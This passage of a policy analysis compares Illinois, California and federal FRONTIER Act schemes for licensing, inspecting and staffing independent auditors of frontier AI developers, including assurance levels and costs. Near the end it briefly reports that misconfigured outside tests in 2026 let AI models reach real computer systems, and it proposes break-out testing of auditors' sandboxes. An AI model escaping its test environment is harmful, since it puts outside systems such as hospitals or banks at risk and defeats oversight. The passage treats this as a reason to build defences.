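This leaves the choice of tests to the applicants. Fathom, which developed the IVO model, argues that no legislature can write rules fast enough to keep up with AI, so the law should set one public standard and let competing verifiers improve their methods for meeting it. The government would revoke the licence of any verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field".

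The bill lists six grounds on which the official must revoke a licence:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
- a model it verified turns out not to have acceptable safeguards;
- its methods become obsolete;
- it breaks its other duties under the licensing section.

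The fourth ground includes a defence that lets an IVO keep its licence if it had reported the relevant weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and the developer's failure to act was to blame. This rewards honest reporting, but also excessive caution. An IVO that lists 200 possible weaknesses in every report is more likely to have mentioned the one that later matters, but the official then has to find the two or three serious ones among them.

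Fathom's argument depends on failures being discovered. If a verifier misses a fault in the defences against theft, nobody may notice for years, because most faults never lead to a catastrophe. Revoking a licence is also difficult when few firms hold one. If two IVOs assess five developers and one IVO loses its licence, the other may not be able to take on its clients. The bill requires the official to write rules on corrective action as well as loss of licence, and those rules should include fines and temporary limits on new work.

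The immunity that comes with a licence is both too broad and too narrow. It would protect a careless IVO from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe, as explained in the discussion of who pays the auditor. But it covers only claims for losses from a catastrophe, so a developer could still sue over a harsh report that drove away customers. Brundage and colleagues cite such lawsuits as a reason auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They want a narrower protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practices, but not one that leaves neither the developer nor the auditor liable. The bill is also unclear on whether a subcontractor, which needs no licence of its own, shares the IVO's immunity, and a biosecurity laboratory with ten employees would want to know that before agreeing to help.

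The four schemes compare as follows.

| | Illinois Act | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Open standard | Compulsory register | Voluntary designation | Compulsory licence for IVOs |
| Who judges competence beforehand | The developer | Nobody | State agency | Commerce Department official |
| How an auditor loses its status | No procedure | Removal after a violation | Suspension or termination | Revocation |
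| Routine inspection of finished audits | No | No | Not specified | No, but the official can order a recheck |

### What inspection adds to a licence

A licence shows that a firm seemed capable when it applied, but it is little evidence of how thoroughly the firm has worked since. Accounting is a licensed profession, yet reviewers in the federal study of Single Audits described earlier found barely half of the sampled audits by private accountants acceptable.

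Auditors of US listed companies must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC supervises. The board writes auditing standards, inspects firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and those with fewer at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, question the audit team and read the files to see whether the evidence supports the signed opinion.

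In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that the auditor had signed without enough evidence in 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poor audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. These gaps show up only in the auditors' files, so a reader of the signed opinions could not have found them.

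Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspectors. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff who obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which let the firm revise its files beforehand. In 2019, it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training tests.

The PCAOB also depends on political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision.

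The FRONTIER Act would give an official most of the powers needed to inspect IVOs, but no duty to use them. IVOs and developers would have to keep the evidence behind each assessment for at least five years and show it to the official on request. Suppose an IVO commits in its plan to repeating a tenth of a developer's biology tests. The official could ask for the logs to check that it did, but could also accept the IVO's reports for years without checking. Congress should require the official to inspect every IVO at least once a year.

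Brundage and colleagues want a new body modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit so it could pay staff more than the government does, but the government would have final approval over its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their credentials. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. People from outside both AI and auditing would hold a significant share of the board seats, and several governments could appoint and remove board members so that none of them controlled it. Giving several governments this power may be hard to combine with access to security-sensitive files, since the United States is unlikely to let other governments' appointees oversee a review of how its companies protect their models.

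The PCAOB oversees the audits of thousands of companies, while an AI overseer might have six developers' audits to check each year. A separate institution could be expensive for so little work, and a small team inside an existing regulator might be enough at first. With so few audits, the team could inspect every one, so it would need to keep secret only which findings it planned to recheck.

Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists to pay for public reports, at least quarterly, on how much auditing capacity there is and how good it is. One measure they propose is whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A researcher could test this cheaply by giving three firms the same file from an invented developer and comparing their opinions. If one firm approved the developer's safeguards and two failed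 them, lawmakers would learn that the profession wasn't ready to judge whether safeguards are adequate.

### The missing profession

Opponents of the Illinois bill argued that it was too early to require audits. Even after amendments clarified who may audit, Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make very subjective judgements "without established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails". The Malackowskis support the law but agree with much of her description. They write that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist".

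The objection is stronger against the federal assessment than against the Illinois audit. An IVO needs some agreed idea of how safe is safe enough before it can decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor needs only the framework and the test logs to check that a developer ran the 200 biology questions it promised to run. Illinois auditors will face a similar problem where a framework is vague, because they can't tell whether a developer has kept a promise of "appropriate" protection against theft. The state could require developers to write commitments that an outsider can check, such as limiting access to a model's parameters to 50 named employees. This would remove much of the subjectivity, and the state wouldn't have to wait for a national standard.

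Supporters of mandates reply that professions grow because someone needs them. The Malackowskis give three American examples. The Chicago Board of Trade introduced standard grades for grain, so buyers no longer had to inspect every wagon. An insurance investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical products when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. Congress passed securities laws in 1933 and 1934 that built up the profession of auditing company accounts.

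These examples support a weaker conclusion than "mandates create professions". Merchants created the grain grades and insurers needed the electrical tests, but no law required either. The securities laws did mandate audits, but they expanded an existing profession, since New York had licensed public accountants since 1896. The Malackowskis themselves say that a way to measure the technology comes first and the profession forms around it.

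A mandate can also create a bad profession, since demand alone seems to attract people willing to sign reports without ensuring that the reports are honest or complete. Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits attracted plenty of auditors, but their reports became more honest only after researchers introduced rechecks, assigned auditors to plants and fixed their pay. The Digital Services Act drew large accounting firms into a new field within two years, but they declined to judge compliance with some of the most important duties.

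Waiting for a mature profession also has a drawback, because auditors can't develop methods for examining a frontier developer without examining one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that demand should increase the supply of auditors, but warn that asking for the impossible encourages corner-cutting. These points favour starting with compliance audits, which are feasible now, and adding judgements of adequacy once different auditors can reach the same conclusion from the same file.

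### A fixed date or the first licence

Illinois moved the start of its audits from 2027 to 2028 while the bill was in the Senate, giving auditors another year to prepare. The date is now fixed, so if there are too few competent firms on 1 January 2028, a developer will have to hire one that isn't competent or break the law.

The federal compliance audit would also start on a fixed schedule, one year after the bill became law. The duty to retain an IVO would instead begin one year after the official first licensed an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after a developer qualified as very large, whichever was later.

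If Congress enacted the July text on 1 July 2027, the official would have to issue licensing rules by late December. If the first IVO then got its licence in June 2028, developers would have until June 2029 to retain one, and the first report could come as late as December 2029, almost two and a half years after enactment.

The official could also delay the start date, because the bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a licence. An administration that disliked the law could prevent the duty from ever beginning by finding every applicant's plan inadequate.

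The federal clock could also start too early, because it starts for every very large developer once one IVO has room for one client. If five developers qualify and the only licensed firm can take on one, the other four could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor when none is available. A court or the Attorney General would probably be lenient, but Congress could avoid the problem by counting how many clients the licensed firms can take on instead of how many firms there are.

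A better rule would combine a fixed date with a narrow exception. A developer that couldn't find an auditor would show the regulator which qualified firms it had approached and why each had refused. The regulator could then postpone that developer's audit by up to six months and publish the decision. Auditors would know when to expect demand, and neither a developer nor an official could delay the whole scheme. The EU's Code of Practice is looser, because it lets a company that finds no evaluator go ahead without one.

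### Four levels of assurance

The number of auditors a country needs depends on how thorough each audit has to be. Brundage and colleagues give rough figures for four levels of audit, though they describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
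| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Careless safety work; test results picked to look good | Undisclosed training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion by several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

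The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first level, the auditor tests one system through the same kind of access customers have, reads what the company provides and interviews a few people. At the second, it repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads records of how managers decided to release a model, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers are using. At the third, it can examine any system or decision, and someone other than the developer pays. At the fourth, several separate teams make unannounced visits and check the hardware for tampering.

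In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the second could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in shared methods and ways to protect secrets. The third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with large investments.

Illinois doesn't specify a level. One auditor could spend three weeks reading documents and find that a developer "substantially complied", while another could reach the same finding after six months with the test logs. Auditors must describe their methods in their reports, but few readers will be able to judge from a redacted description how much work the auditor did. A developer that can get the same conclusion for $400,000 or $1.5 million has a reason to choose the cheaper audit. The legislature should require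 the second level for every large developer and make auditors state the level next to their conclusion.

### Who could do the work

Suppose Illinois covers six developers, and a second-level audit takes eight people six months. The six audits would take 24 person-years. At $400,000 per person-year, the figure used earlier for public auditors, they would cost $9.6 million, or $1.6 million per developer. Continuing federal assessments would need more people: 75 if each of five very large developers needed 15 all year, at a total cost of $30 million. Developers can easily afford both, so money isn't the main limit.

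Little public evidence exists on how many people are qualified. The 2026 embedding agreements give some idea of scale. METR placed six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research assigned six to its four-month project at OpenAI. Given those numbers, 24 auditors seems achievable by 2028 and 75 looks difficult, especially since the same specialists also test new models before release. Rechecks and inspections would need more people, who must be independent of the first group.

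Large accounting firms have the most staff and already know how to check an organisation against a written set of controls, which is the form of audit Illinois requires. The Malackowskis expect these firms to have little trouble hiring AI experts, but more trouble fitting that expertise into a method that still satisfies auditing standards and independence rules. The Illinois market is also small by these firms' standards. If three of them split the $9.6 million, each would earn $3.2 million a year. A large firm might still enter because thousands of other businesses could later want their own AI systems checked.

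**Specialist evaluators** like METR and Apollo understand the models much better, but they mostly test models rather than check whether managers followed a written policy. Brundage and colleagues found that as of December 2025, outside assessments concentrated on what models can do and rarely covered how companies govern risk. Illinois's ban covers only financial interests. The Malackowskis overstate it when they suggest that it forbids the research relationships many evaluators have with developers, though some of those relationships may involve a financial interest.

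An accounting firm could check board minutes, access records and release decisions, while evaluators test the models and judge the developer's own tests. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it, and Illinois accepts auditors that contract with safety experts. The lead firm could soften a technical finding it doesn't fully understand, so the audit report should include each specialist's conclusions in the specialist's own words and state any disagreements.

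The UK and US governments have institutes that test some frontier models before release. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts to do most of the auditing. But a small public team could inspect private audits and repeat the most sensitive tests, which takes far fewer people than auditing every developer. It could also train staff who later work for private auditors.

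Brundage and colleagues see universities as another source of auditors. Many graduate students and researchers already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. They would need training in gathering and documenting evidence, which could take months, so a state that wants them in 2028 should start paying for courses in 2027. The proposed accreditation programme would help by certifying people separately in areas such as biosecurity or information security, so that a biologist could qualify to assess one chapter of an audit without learning to assess the rest.

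A shortage of auditors might not be obvious at first, because Illinois sets no deadline for the audit report. An overworked firm could accept four clients and finish only two of the audits. England's council audits fell behind in much the same way. If auditors had a deadline and had to explain publicly when they missed it, the shortage would become visible in the first year.

An auditor's own security should also be a condition of eligibility, because in 2026 misconfigured outside tests let AI models reach real computer systems. The FRONTIER Act requires applicants to submit a plan covering their methods, subcontractors and qualifications, but not the security of the computers on which they run tests. Both US texts let developers impose security rules on auditors, but a developer mainly wants to protect its own secrets and may not check whether a test could harm a hospital or a bank. The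 licensing official could require each applicant to have an outside security firm try to break out of its test environment before the applicant handles an unreleased model, and every year afterwards.
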